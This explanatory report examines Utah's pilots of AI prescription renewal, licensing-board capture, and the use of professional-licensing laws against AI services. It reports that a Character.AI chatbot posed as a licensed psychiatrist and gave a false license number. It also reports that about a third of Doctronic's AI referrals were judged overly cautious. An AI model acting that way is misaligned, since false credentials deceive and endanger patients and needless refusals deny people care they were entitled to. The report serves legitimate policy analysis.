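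According to the memo, however, ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Covering clinicians work through queues of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The comparison is fair for patients who would otherwise get a hurried renewal. It is less convincing for emergency refills, because those are meant to cover a gap, while Doctronic's AI may renew a drug for 90 days more than once. The memo also concedes that past records matter most in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers.

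The office considered requiring patients to either let Doctronic retrieve their records or accept a free video appointment before getting a renewal. It instead recommended that the company encourage patients to do one or the other and record why any declined. The office worried that a strict rule would shut out people without a regular doctor, about 22 percent of Utah adults by one estimate. But those people could still have qualified through the free appointment, so the strict rule would have burdened them less than the office suggested in its memo.

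### How much do physicians have to check?

In phase one, a physician approves every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterward. In phase three, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month and analyze the referred cases every quarter.

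The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure but sets no pass marks. The measures include how often physicians agree with the AI and, from phase two, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. The office could therefore accept 85 percent agreement or reject 99 percent without breaking any stated rule. Even a perfect phase one would leave considerable doubt, since by the rule of three, 250 independent cases without a serious error are compatible with a serious error rate of up to 1.2 percent.

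The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it has since changed the condition for leaving phase one. Each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. This should produce much more evidence. If the groups are the nine drug classes in the original list, physicians will approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before every drug has left phase one.

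A group of drugs could still qualify mainly on its easiest ones. For example, common blood-pressure tablets are in the same group as sacubitril-valsartan, a heart-failure drug that requires closer monitoring. Even if nearly all of the 250 prescriptions were for blood-pressure tablets, the heart-failure drug would advance with them.

Press accounts describe less review in phase two than the signed agreement requires. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10 percent of cases in that phase, and Dinsmore's account also goes straight from the first 250 renewals in each drug class to a sample of about 10 percent. The agreement requires physicians to review every case in phase two, and the FAQ's list of later changes does not include a switch to sampling.

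The difference matters because physicians who review only a sample can miss serious errors. If the AI made a serious error in one of every 200 renewals, physicians who reviewed 1,000 renewals would have a better than 99 percent chance of seeing at least one error. If they reviewed a random 100 of the 1,000, they would have a 61 percent chance of seeing no errors.

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began, so no renewal had yet reached a pharmacy without a physician's approval. The state was evidently willing to wait, which reflects well on the staged design. But the 12-month term began when the parties signed in October 2025, more than two months before the public launch, and continuing past October 2026 required a new decision. Utah law allows up to two one-year extensions. Even with both, three years is a short time to observe the effects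 of drugs that people take for decades.

### What did the first results show?

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. They judged 69 percent of the referrals appropriate and 31 percent overly cautious.

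Out of every 100 requests, physicians readily approved about 66 of the AI's renewals and questioned six. They considered 19 of its referrals justified and nine unnecessary. Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Without that number, nobody can calculate how precise these figures are.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. When one questioned a renewal, a second reviewed the case. At least one physician considered the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. This procedure could only raise the figure, because no second physician checked the renewals that the first had approved. A fairer test would also have had second physicians review a random sample of the approved renewals.

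The 97 percent figure also implies that the second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. That supports the state's view that much of the disagreement reflected differences between physicians. But in the remaining third, or roughly two in every 100 requests, both physicians wanted more information than the AI had obtained. Those renewals deserve more attention than the average suggests.

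All these figures measure agreement based on the information the AI had collected. If the AI had no record of a patient's failing kidney, both it and the reviewer might approve the renewal, and the results would count this as a success. Reviewers who see the AI's recommendation may also defer to it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, but that comparison would not reveal either problem.

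The early safety evidence was reassuring but limited. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic had rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found possible vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

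Physicians had approved every renewal in that period, so the record reflects their work as well as the AI's. The agreement also requires Doctronic to report complaints and injuries only if it becomes aware of them. A patient hospitalized with a bleeding ulcer may never tell the company that renewed their painkillers. An independent evaluation could look for such cases in hospital records. The state told the medical board that it had started a third-party evaluation, but the presentation included no findings.

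Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. But the office welcomed the AI's caution in its data sheet and said of reducing it, "we aren't rushing to see that happen." Tuning would change which patients get a renewal without seeing a physician, yet the agreement does not require the company to repeat a phase afterward. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, has warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a vendor alters a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

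### The medical board asks for a suspension

On April 20, 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office asking it to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because someone who keeps renewing a drug without assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

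The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the AI office and the licensing division pointed out that a physician was approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan. They described the board's role as advisory. They also objected that, under Utah's open-meetings law, the members should have made such a recommendation in a public meeting.

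The state had the better argument about suspension. Because a physician was approving each renewal, stopping the pilot would have prevented little harm and ended the collection of data. The board's concern about unassessed patients applies more strongly to phase two. But the board was right to complain about not being consulted, since it advises the state on physicians and the state had signed the agreement months earlier without telling it.

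Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the call for suspension in May. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal-medicine physicians, urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

Relations have since improved. According to mid-2026 minutes of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, its chair, Alan Smith, asked whether members could form a working group with the office. The group now meets regularly with the office and sees new proposals before the office approves them. The office has also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 proposals and several long-term models of regulation. In one model, which resembles physician licensing, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would handle enforcement.

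### What the state changed after the launch

Critics influenced the drug list. Clinicians consulted by the office removed several drugs before the launch, but flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats and can also cause dangerous ones, stayed on. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about it and other drugs, and the office recommended removing it in a May memo. According to the FAQ, flecainide is now off the list, as is butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets.

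The memo proposed a fixed set of questions before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all help prevent blood clots. The questions would cover bleeding, warning signs of a stroke, interacting drugs and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about 90 days and twice a year after that, with current laboratory results on file.

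These proposals are in tension with the memo's defense of the pilot, which partly relies on the claim that the list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But they show how a state can limit permission for a few drugs without closing the whole service. A nursing board with doubts about one drug could seldom act as precisely, because it would have to change the rules for thousands of practitioners.

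The office also found a problem in Doctronic's terms of service. The agreement preserved patients' right to sue, but the terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for claims about AI renewals. Its FAQ now states that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

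### From renewals to first prescriptions

In April 2026, Utah approved a second pilot, with Legion Health. Its AI renews maintenance drugs for depression and anxiety, and must refer anyone who is pregnant or shows signs of suicidality, mania or severe side effects. Legion's agreement sets numerical pass marks, which Doctronic's original agreement did not, according to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. By October, the state had also authorized August AI to handle renewals and Expect Fitness to assess patients and deliver physical-therapy exercises. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

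Nolla Health's pilot, which the state approved in October 2026, goes further because its AI can diagnose acne and start treatment. The headline *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) could suggest that no physician is involved, but *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026).

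The state's FAQ supports Bruce. At first, two independent Utah physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy, which is stricter than the single approval in Doctronic's phase one.

| Pilot | What the AI may do | Review before the pharmacy gets the prescription | Pass mark for the next stage | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | One physician, originally for 250 patients and now for 250 prescriptions in each medication group | None in the original agreement | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, then 5 to 10 percent a month |
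| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | One physician, for 250 requests | More than 98 percent agreement | Every one of the next 1,000 requests, with more than 99 percent agreement, then monthly samples |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose acne and prescribe creams and gels | Two physicians, for every prescription in the first stage | At least 95 percent agreement and no missed safety stop across hundreds of cases | Weekly review, then at least 10 percent a month |

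Doctronic's results suggest that choosing a pass mark is hard. Its 91 percent agreement would miss both Legion's and Nolla's thresholds, while its 97 percent would meet only Nolla's. To exceed 98 percent, Legion can have at most four disagreements in 250 requests. If its reviewers questioned renewals as often as Doctronic's did, there would be about 22. Some of those might reflect differences between physicians, so a good system could fail. Reviewers could also feel pressure to approve doubtful renewals. A pass mark should therefore come with a rule for settling disagreements, preferably by physicians the company does not employ.

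Nolla's AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects. Fixed rules block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Patients can report most of these facts themselves, but the AI has to judge how severe the acne is, so that limit is only as reliable as its judgment.

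How well the requirement of no missed safety stops tests the system also depends on which patients apply. If only ten of the first 300 patients were pregnant, a perfect record of stopping for pregnancy would be based on ten cases. The physicians could add invented patients who reveal a pregnancy late in the conversation or describe it indirectly.

Companies must report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, which pauses the AI's independent work and restores physician review of every case. The AI can therefore lose its independence quickly, provided someone connects the injury with the prescription. Acne is a good condition for testing this rule because a patient whose face is burning will probably complain within days, whereas damage from a badly managed blood-pressure drug can take years to appear.

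## Do licensing boards protect the public or the profession?

Licensing boards protect both the public and the profession to some extent, but they seem better at keeping people out of an occupation than at removing dangerous practitioners. Members of the occupation hold most of the seats, so they decide who may compete with them and whether to punish their colleagues. If a state gave physicians this power over AI agents, they would vote on whether to admit a much cheaper competitor. Giving the seats to people from AI companies instead would only put a different interest group in control of the board.

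### Why do practitioners regulate their own competitors?

When a legislature licenses an occupation, it usually delegates the job of running the system to a board of people who know the work, rather than creating a government department. There is no "Bureau of Hair Braiding," as the economist Alex Tabarrok notes in his book review *The Licensing Racket* (Marginal Revolution, 2025). Vanderbilt Law School describes this as a "grand bargain," in which a profession agrees to regulate itself for the public's safety in exchange for trust and freedom from government interference.

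Governors appoint most board members, but the occupation often influences whom they choose. Eight states make the governor pick dental board members from a list that a dental association supplies, according to *Guardians or Gatekeepers?*, a report from Pacific Legal Foundation, a nonprofit law firm that sues licensing boards. Some boards reserve seats for the public, but the foundation's *Choosing the Gatekeepers* notes that public members are usually so few that the other members can easily outvote them.

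Board members usually keep practicing their profession while they serve, and the board meets several times a year. License fees pay for many boards, including the staff who process applications and investigate complaints. A dentist on a dental board can recognize a bad filling, but also stands to lose money if the board lets someone cheaper do dental work.

### Who controls the boards?

*Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth, 2017) examines the statutes behind all 1,790 state licensing boards. Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, found that 1,515 boards must have a majority of members licensed by the board itself. About 78 percent of all the boards can write rules as well as apply them.

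In practice, license holders have even more control than the statutes suggest. Allensworth also read the minutes of more than 80 boards and found that public seats were often empty. Maine's board for radiologic technologists should have had nine members, four of them license holders, but five seats were vacant and three of the four remaining members were license holders. On New Jersey's six-member court reporting board, license holders had a majority for every decision from 2014 onward, and sometimes only two members attended, both court reporters. South Carolina's dental board has a public member who may not vote on licensing exams. Allensworth could read only minutes that boards had posted online, so these examples do not show how common such problems are.

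Some boards have faced serious accusations of abusing their power, although a majority of license holders on a board does not prove abuse. A hearing-aid company in Tennessee alleged that board members wrote and graded an entry exam that only 10 percent of the company's employees passed, while the members' own employees did much better. In Texas, the telemedicine company Teladoc challenged a rule that required a doctor to meet a patient in person before treating them remotely. Pennsylvania's auctioneer board fined a man who auctioned toy trains online without a license.

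In *The Licensing Racket*, a 2025 book based on four years of interviews, Allensworth argues that boards are strict about who enters a profession but lenient toward dangerous people already in it, including doctors who contributed to the opioid crisis. In an interview for Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), Allensworth described a Tennessee programmer who sold schools and hospitals AI software that recognized the faces of people they wanted to keep out. The state's alarm installers' board decided that this required an alarm installer's license. The programmer said that getting one would take months, and competitors caught up in the meantime.

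Allensworth attributes only part of this to greed. Allensworth told Marketplace that board members are experts in their profession but not in regulation or its consequences. If the main problem is ignorance, a state could add economists and engineers to the board and leave the practitioners in place. The new members would also need enough votes to stop the practitioners if the main problem is self-interest.

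### How often do boards discipline doctors?

The best-known figures on medical boards come from Public Citizen's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, which counts an action as serious if it clearly affects a physician's ability to practice. Ohio had the highest rate, 1.82 serious actions a year per 1,000 physicians, and Indiana had the lowest, 0.17, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How well is the public protected from bad doctors?*. The national rate had fallen since the previous ranking.

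Public Citizen assumes that physicians are about as likely to be incompetent or to misbehave in one state as in another. Real differences between physicians could explain some of the gap, as could physicians being licensed in one state but working mostly in another. But these factors are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. The figures therefore suggest that some boards miss dangerous physicians or discipline them lightly, though they don't show how many dangerous physicians there are or whether even Ohio's rate is high enough.

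According to The Hospitalist, Robert Oshel, who helped write an earlier ranking, blamed inadequate budgets, differences in enforcement and physicians' domination of the boards. Physicians hold most of the board seats in both Ohio and Indiana, so their domination cannot explain much of the gap between the two states. Money and effort may matter more. Public Citizen has criticized medical boards for having too little money and staff and for waiting for complaints instead of looking for problems, according to Connecticut Public (2021).

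Wisconsin's experience suggests that a board of practitioners can become stricter. The Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services reported that the state rose from 24th to 8th between two of the rankings, and it ranked third for 2021 to 2023. Its physicians probably did not become that much worse within a few years. The board's chair credited members determined to "weed out any bad actors."

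### What can boards say in their defense?

The strongest argument for having practitioners on a board is their expertise. A complaint may depend on whether a surgeon should have stopped an operation earlier, and few people outside surgery can judge that. But a surgeon can testify about it without voting on the case. Surgical expertise is also little help in deciding whether a cheaper competitor would benefit patients.

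Boards also cost taxpayers little, since members work part-time and license holders' fees fund the boards. But the public may lose more than it saves if investigators have too little money to pursue difficult cases, or if the boards' rules raise prices.

Due process may partly explain why boards are strict about entry but lenient in discipline. Applicants normally have to prove that they are qualified, but to revoke a license, a board has to prove misconduct and give the practitioner notice and a hearing, and a court may reverse a hasty decision. Discipline would therefore be slower than refusal even if nobody on the board favored colleagues. A state can act faster against an AI agent, as Utah can against Doctronic's agent, because suspending it does not end a person's career.

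### The North Carolina teeth-whitening case

In the 1990s, dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth. By 2003, people who weren't dentists were offering the service for less, many of them in shopping malls. *Review of North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (Saunders, 2024), a briefing for state legislators, reports that dentists complained to the state dental board, mostly about the low prices. Six of the board's eight members were dentists elected by other dentists. The other two, a hygienist and a consumer, took no part in the investigation that followed.

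In 2006 the dental board sent at least 47 letters ordering teeth whiteners to stop. The next year it persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn cosmetologists against offering whitening, and it suggested that mall operators consider expelling the whiteners. State law prohibited unlicensed dentistry but did not mention whitening. The dental board could have proposed a rule, which a state commission would have reviewed, but it relied on the letters instead.

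The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal antitrust law, brought a case against the board in 2010 and ordered it to stop sending the letters. The board argued that it was immune because it was a state agency. Since 1943, the Supreme Court has held that antitrust law does not stop a state from restricting competition as a matter of its own policy. If North Carolina's legislature had reserved whitening for dentists, the FTC could not have challenged the law on antitrust grounds.

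In February 2015, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. It held that when active members of an occupation make up "a controlling number" of a board's decision makers, the board is immune only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises how the board carries it out. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decision, rather than merely have the power to do so, must be able to veto or change the decision, and must not participate in the market.

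Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the case should have ended there because the board was "unmistakably a state agency," according to ABA Journal's *SCOTUS smiles on nondentist teeth whiteners, allows antitrust action against dentistry board*. Allensworth defends the majority's approach, which considered what the members stood to gain instead of what the state called the board. Without immunity, members could personally owe a competitor three times its losses. States warned the Court that professionals might therefore refuse to serve, but the Court pointed out that a state can agree to cover members' legal costs and damages.

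Members of an occupation can control a licensing board without holding a majority of its seats. FTC staff guidance (2015) gives the example of a board with three electricians and four other members that needs five votes to pass a rule. No rule can pass without at least one electrician's vote, so the electricians have a veto and the board needs supervision. The guidance also says that a state can avoid the problem by making a board purely advisory or by appointing only people with no financial interest in the occupation.

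The ruling does very little about lenient discipline. A board that ignores a dangerous dentist harms patients, but it does not restrain competition, so antitrust law gives patients no remedy.

### What did states change afterward?

Most of the states that responded to *NC Dental* added supervision of their licensing boards and kept practitioners on them. NASBA's *NC Dental Passed Legislation Impacting Boards of Accountancy* (2017) lists laws in nine states. Georgia let the governor approve or veto board rules. Mississippi gave a similar power to a commission of the governor, the secretary of state and the attorney general. Ohio required a state office to review board actions that could raise prices or exclude competitors. Mississippi and Ohio exempted individual disciplinary cases.

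North Carolina did less. A legislative committee recommended antitrust training for board members and clearer complaint procedures, but Saunders reports that the legislature did not enact the proposals in any of four bills in 2016 and 2017.

Supervision can also be superficial. NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, describes a later case in which a board submitted a rule to a state commissioner, the governor and the legislature, and nobody objected. The FTC ruled that this was only potential supervision, because there was no evidence that the commissioner had analyzed the rule's substance.

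Ten years after the decision, license holders filled about 85 percent of dental board seats, according to *Guardians or Gatekeepers?*. No state had reduced their share, and Texas had cut its public seats from five to two. The report's claim that almost all dental boards violate the Court's standards overstates the ruling. A state may still have a board made up mostly of dentists, but that board is immune from antitrust suits only if the state supervises it.

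### Who would control the Cicero Institute's board?

An AI agent that renews prescriptions for $4 threatens physicians' income much as the whitening kiosks threatened dentists'. Physicians may have good safety reasons to object, as Utah's medical board did when it asked for a suspension. But if they had the power to stop the agent, the public could not easily tell whether they were protecting patients or their own income.

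The Cicero Institute wrote its model bill to prevent that. The bill's advisory board would have nine voting members. Four would be licensed health professionals with at least five years of practice, and one would represent the public. The other four, called members-at-large, would have expertise in a field such as AI, patient safety or health care administration. The governor could remove any member at any time without giving a reason.

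The director of the state licensing division would have final authority and would grant licenses, investigate complaints and discipline companies. The director would need approval from two-thirds of the board's voting members to adopt a general rule that materially restricts AI services or makes it materially harder to enter the market. The director would also have to show in writing that substantial evidence of a safety risk supports the rule and that no less restrictive measure would address the risk. The same conditions would apply to a stricter safety benchmark with either effect.

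Two-thirds of nine is six, which leaves the clinicians well short of control.

| Members who support a restriction | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four clinicians | 4 | Fails |
| Four clinicians and the public member | 5 | Fails |
| Four clinicians, the public member and one member-at-large | 6 | Passes |
| Four clinicians and four members-at-large | 8 | Passes |

The bill has strong protections against capture by clinicians. Even with the public member's support, the clinicians could not repeat what North Carolina's dentists did. The bill would also stop other licensing boards from restricting the lawful use of a licensed AI service.

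However, a restriction needs six votes from the nine-member board, so the four members-at-large could block one by voting together. Version 2.0 of the bill does not prohibit these four from working for AI companies or owning shares in them, though a state's general ethics laws might. Absences would make restrictions even harder to pass, since six votes would still be required if only seven members attended. The director could later relax a restriction without a board vote but would need six votes to restore it.

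AI companies could easily become better organized than patients, because a few companies would each have millions of dollars at stake in a rule, while each patient would have little reason to follow the board's work. The governor's power to remove members makes one elected official accountable for the board, but it might also let a company with influence over the governor sway the board without persuading anyone else.

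Companies that already have licenses may want some restrictions, such as an expensive new test that could keep out smaller competitors. Clinicians who want fewer AI services would also welcome such a test. Allensworth describes a similar risk on a Colorado board that regulates architects, engineers and land surveyors, where each group can gain by approving the others' restrictions in return for support for its own. On the Cicero board, clinicians and members with ties to AI companies could together cast eight votes.

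Any restriction would also need the support of at least one member-at-large, as in the FTC's electrician example. If all four worked for licensed AI companies, the state might need to show that the director had actually reviewed the rule rather than simply approved it.

The supermajority requirement covers only general rules. The director could still suspend one company's license without a board vote, subject to written findings and court review. This would allow a quick response to one dangerous agent, but a fault shared by several companies' agents might require a general rule.

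### Would a federal office paid for by developers be more independent?

Bergman told Penn LDI that developer fees should fund the proposed Office of Clinical AI Oversight, "like the FDA model." Congress introduced fees for drug reviews in 1992 to speed up a slow process. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit a new drug application that includes clinical data, although some small businesses can get the fee waived for their first application. The fee does not depend on whether the FDA approves the drug. In return for the fees, the FDA commits to target times for its reviews. Congress must renew the program every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry beforehand. The FDA now gets nearly half of its budget from fees paid by the companies it regulates.

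Such fees could pay for engineers whom many states could not afford. They also give the industry a regular opportunity to bargain over how the agency works, and companies will ask for faster reviews. This pressure could be greater in an AI office with few companies to regulate. A medical board may collect fees from tens of thousands of physicians, so losing one would barely affect its budget. If five developers each paid $4 million toward an AI office's $20 million budget, losing one would cost the office a fifth of its income.

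Congress could reduce this dependence by guaranteeing the office's budget for several years and sending the fees to the Treasury. The office would then have the same budget whether it approved ten agents or none. The fee could also rise with the number of patients an agent treats, so that a small developer would pay less than a large one.

A federal office would be farther from the state medical associations, but its capture by the profession would affect the whole country. Researchers can at least compare the records of separate state boards, as Public Citizen did with Ohio and Indiana.

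### What would a sound board need?

A board for AI agents would need engineers and clinicians on its staff who could test an agent, rerun old cases and question a company's explanation. Without such staff, board members would have to trust whoever seemed to know the most. The FTC's guidance describes a hypothetical board with this problem, where the public members know little about the board's business and routinely defer to the electricians. The Cicero bill requires an ethicist but no engineer, though the director could hire one.

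The staff would also need access to each agent's records. The bill makes companies keep an unaltered copy of every version of their system for two years, so that auditors can reconstruct how it handled a particular patient. But it exempts parts the company cannot access, such as another company's general-purpose language model. In many agents, that model makes most of the decisions. If its developer withdrew it, auditors might be unable to reconstruct the case. So the board should also require a log of what the agent read, asked and ordered for each patient. Many medical boards wait for complaints, but the staff could check a random sample of these logs every week.

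Voting members should have no financial stake on either side. A retired physician who has permanently given up their license could serve, but not one who has only suspended it, since they may expect to return to practice. Engineers on the board should not own shares in a licensed company or consult for one, and they should have to wait a few years after leaving the board before joining such a company. Practicing clinicians and developers could still give evidence in public. These rules would exclude some of the best-informed people, which is another reason to have a strong permanent staff. The state should also fill empty seats promptly and require a public member to be present for any vote.

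The board should publish the reasons for its decisions, including decisions to approve an agent or relax a restriction. The Cicero bill requires written findings when the director restricts, refuses or disciplines a company, but not when the director approves one. If a board lets an agent renew blood thinners by itself, it should explain how many cases reviewers checked, what errors they found and why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. This would let a rejected competitor see whether the board held its agent to a stricter standard, and an injured patient see whether the board ignored a warning.

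## Are existing licensing laws being used to keep AI out of professional work?

Yes, state officials, competitors and professional associations already use licensing laws against AI companies, and most of those laws predate the technology. The clearest cases involve products presented as doctors or lawyers. Since 2025, a few states have also passed laws that keep AI out of some work even when nobody presents it that way. Some of these rules address a documented danger, but others would exclude safe agents along with dangerous ones.

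### Robot lawyers

Every state restricts the practice of law, but few define it precisely. A common definition covers applying legal rules to a particular person's situation. Anyone may publish a guide to divorce, but a neighbor who takes a fee to tell a couple how to divide their house is probably breaking the law. Software that asks about the house and then drafts the agreement falls between these two cases.

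In January 1999, a federal judge in Texas ruled that the legal software Quicken Family Lawyer engaged in the unauthorized practice of law and banned its sale in the state. Within months, the legislature exempted software with a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court threw out the ban. North Carolina passed a stricter exemption in 2016, after a long dispute between the state bar and the document company LegalZoom. It requires a lawyer licensed in the state to review each template and bars companies from disclaiming liability to their customers. The review requirement suits fixed forms, but an AI agent writes new text for each customer, so a lawyer has no template to approve in advance.

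DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", planned in early 2023 to have its AI coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. Its founder, Joshua Browder, dropped the plan and said state bar officials had threatened prosecution. An Illinois law firm sued DoNotPay for unauthorized practice, but a federal judge dismissed the case because the firm had not shown that DoNotPay had harmed it.

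The FTC had more success without using licensing law. It treated the robot-lawyer claim as false advertising because DoNotPay had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. A final order in 2025 required the company to pay $193,000. DoNotPay can still sell its service, but it may not claim that the service performs like a lawyer unless it has evidence.

In March 2026, the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life alleged in a suit against OpenAI that ChatGPT had practiced law without a license by helping a woman try to reopen a disability case she had already settled. The insurer says it had to respond to dozens of baseless filings. Those filings may have cost it money, but judges can already penalize people who file baseless motions. A ruling that ChatGPT's help was unauthorized practice could affect many other people. For example, a tenant with a good defense against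 eviction could lose the same help, which would benefit the landlord.

The Israel Bar Association has threatened to shut down a startup whose AI helps drivers appeal traffic fines, according to an unsigned Spokes Wiki page, *Professional Licensing as AI Regulation (Unauthorized Practice of Law)*. The association relies on a 1961 law and argues that algorithms lack the oversight, ethical duties and liability insurance that lawyers have. Critics call the association a "closed guild" whose rules price ordinary people out. They also ask whether it will enforce the law equally against global technology companies, whose chatbots can also draft appeals.

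Suppose a driver gets a $150 ticket and a lawyer charges $300 to contest it. Hiring the lawyer would lose money even if the driver were certain to win. An AI service that charges $20 and wins 30 percent of its appeals would save the driver an average of $25, but if each failed appeal added a $50 late penalty, the driver would instead lose an average of $10. A regulator could determine whether the service saves drivers money by asking for its results, and could require the service to carry insurance without requiring a lawyer.

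Some states have created legal ways to offer services like this. Arizona has let people who aren't lawyers own law firms since 2021, so a technology company can sell legal services there if licensed lawyers are responsible for the work. Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox in 2020 for legal services that would otherwise be unauthorized practice, including some that rely on software.

### Pennsylvania and the chatbot psychiatrist

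On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people create chatbot characters for others to talk to. According to the complaint, as summarized in Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026), the service has more than 18 million characters. One of them, "Emilie", was described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with it about 45,500 times by mid-April.

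The Character.AI chatbot claimed to have attended medical school and practiced psychiatry for seven years, according to the law firm Dechert's account of Pennsylvania's complaint. When a state investigator asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave a false license number. Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* reports that when asked whether it could do an assessment for antidepressants, it answered, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

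Pennsylvania sued Character.AI under its existing Medical Practice Act, which forbids any person or entity without a license to pose as a licensed medical professional, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. The state has also set up a complaint form, a hotline and a 12-member task force to look for other chatbots that may be practicing without a license. Kentucky has sued the same company under consumer law, alleging harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026).

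Character.AI tells users that its characters are fictional, but that notice is less convincing when a character answers a direct question with a license number. The reasoning behind any ruling will matter more than who wins. If a court objects only to the false credentials, the company can comply by stopping its characters from claiming them. But if the court decides that the conversation itself was the practice of medicine, a chatbot that truthfully calls itself an AI could break the law by discussing the same symptoms, which would put every general-purpose chatbot that answers health questions at risk in Pennsylvania.

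### What do the new state laws forbid?

The new laws restrict AI to different degrees. A ban on deception would let an app for people who have panic attacks teach breathing exercises but not call itself a psychologist. A ban on the act of treatment would stop the app from treating panic attacks at all, whatever it called itself. A rule that a license holder must decide would let the app draft a treatment plan, but a psychologist would have to approve it.

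| Law | What it forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 489, in force since January 2026 | Terms in an AI product or its advertising that falsely imply care from a licensed human | Health information from an AI that makes no such claim |
| Oregon HB 2748, in force since January 2026 | Use of "registered nurse" and other nursing titles by anything nonhuman | The same AI product under another name |
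| Nevada AB 406, in force since July 2025 | AI built to do what would count as mental health care if a person did it; claims that AI can provide such care; use of AI by licensed providers to treat patients directly | Administrative help for providers |
| Illinois HB 1806, in force since August 2025 | Therapy that a licensed professional does not conduct; therapeutic conversations between AI and clients; AI treatment plans without a professional's approval | Administrative and some supporting work for therapists; self-help material that does not claim to be therapy |

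California's law extends older rules against posing as a health professional to companies that develop or deploy AI. Nevada bans AI both from posing as a professional and from doing the professional work itself, and companies that break its rules face penalties of up to $15,000. Illinois also bans AI from doing the work and requires a license holder to make the decisions, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

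Oregon's law protects only the title "nurse." Patients may assume that an "AI nurse" meets the standards of a nursing license, even though they are unlikely to mistake it for a human. In 2024 Hippocratic AI advertised agents for $9 an hour that could phone patients about things like preparing for surgery. The law would not stop agents from making those calls under another title, so it offers nurses little protection from cheaper competition.

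### Could Washington override these laws?

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for proposed legislation to override them. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

A federal override might also leave the oldest restrictions in place. The House moratorium exempted general laws that treat AI like comparable systems. Under a similar exemption, Pennsylvania could probably still enforce its Medical Practice Act, which applies to anyone who poses as a doctor. The Illinois law would be more vulnerable because it singles out AI. An override could therefore remove the rules written for AI and leave companies to guess how courts will apply much older ones.

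The FDA could also become involved. In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper that considered assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed, according to Axios. It is unclear whether FDA approval of an AI therapist through such an assessment would override a state ban, because states have traditionally decided who may practice.

### What do the professions say?

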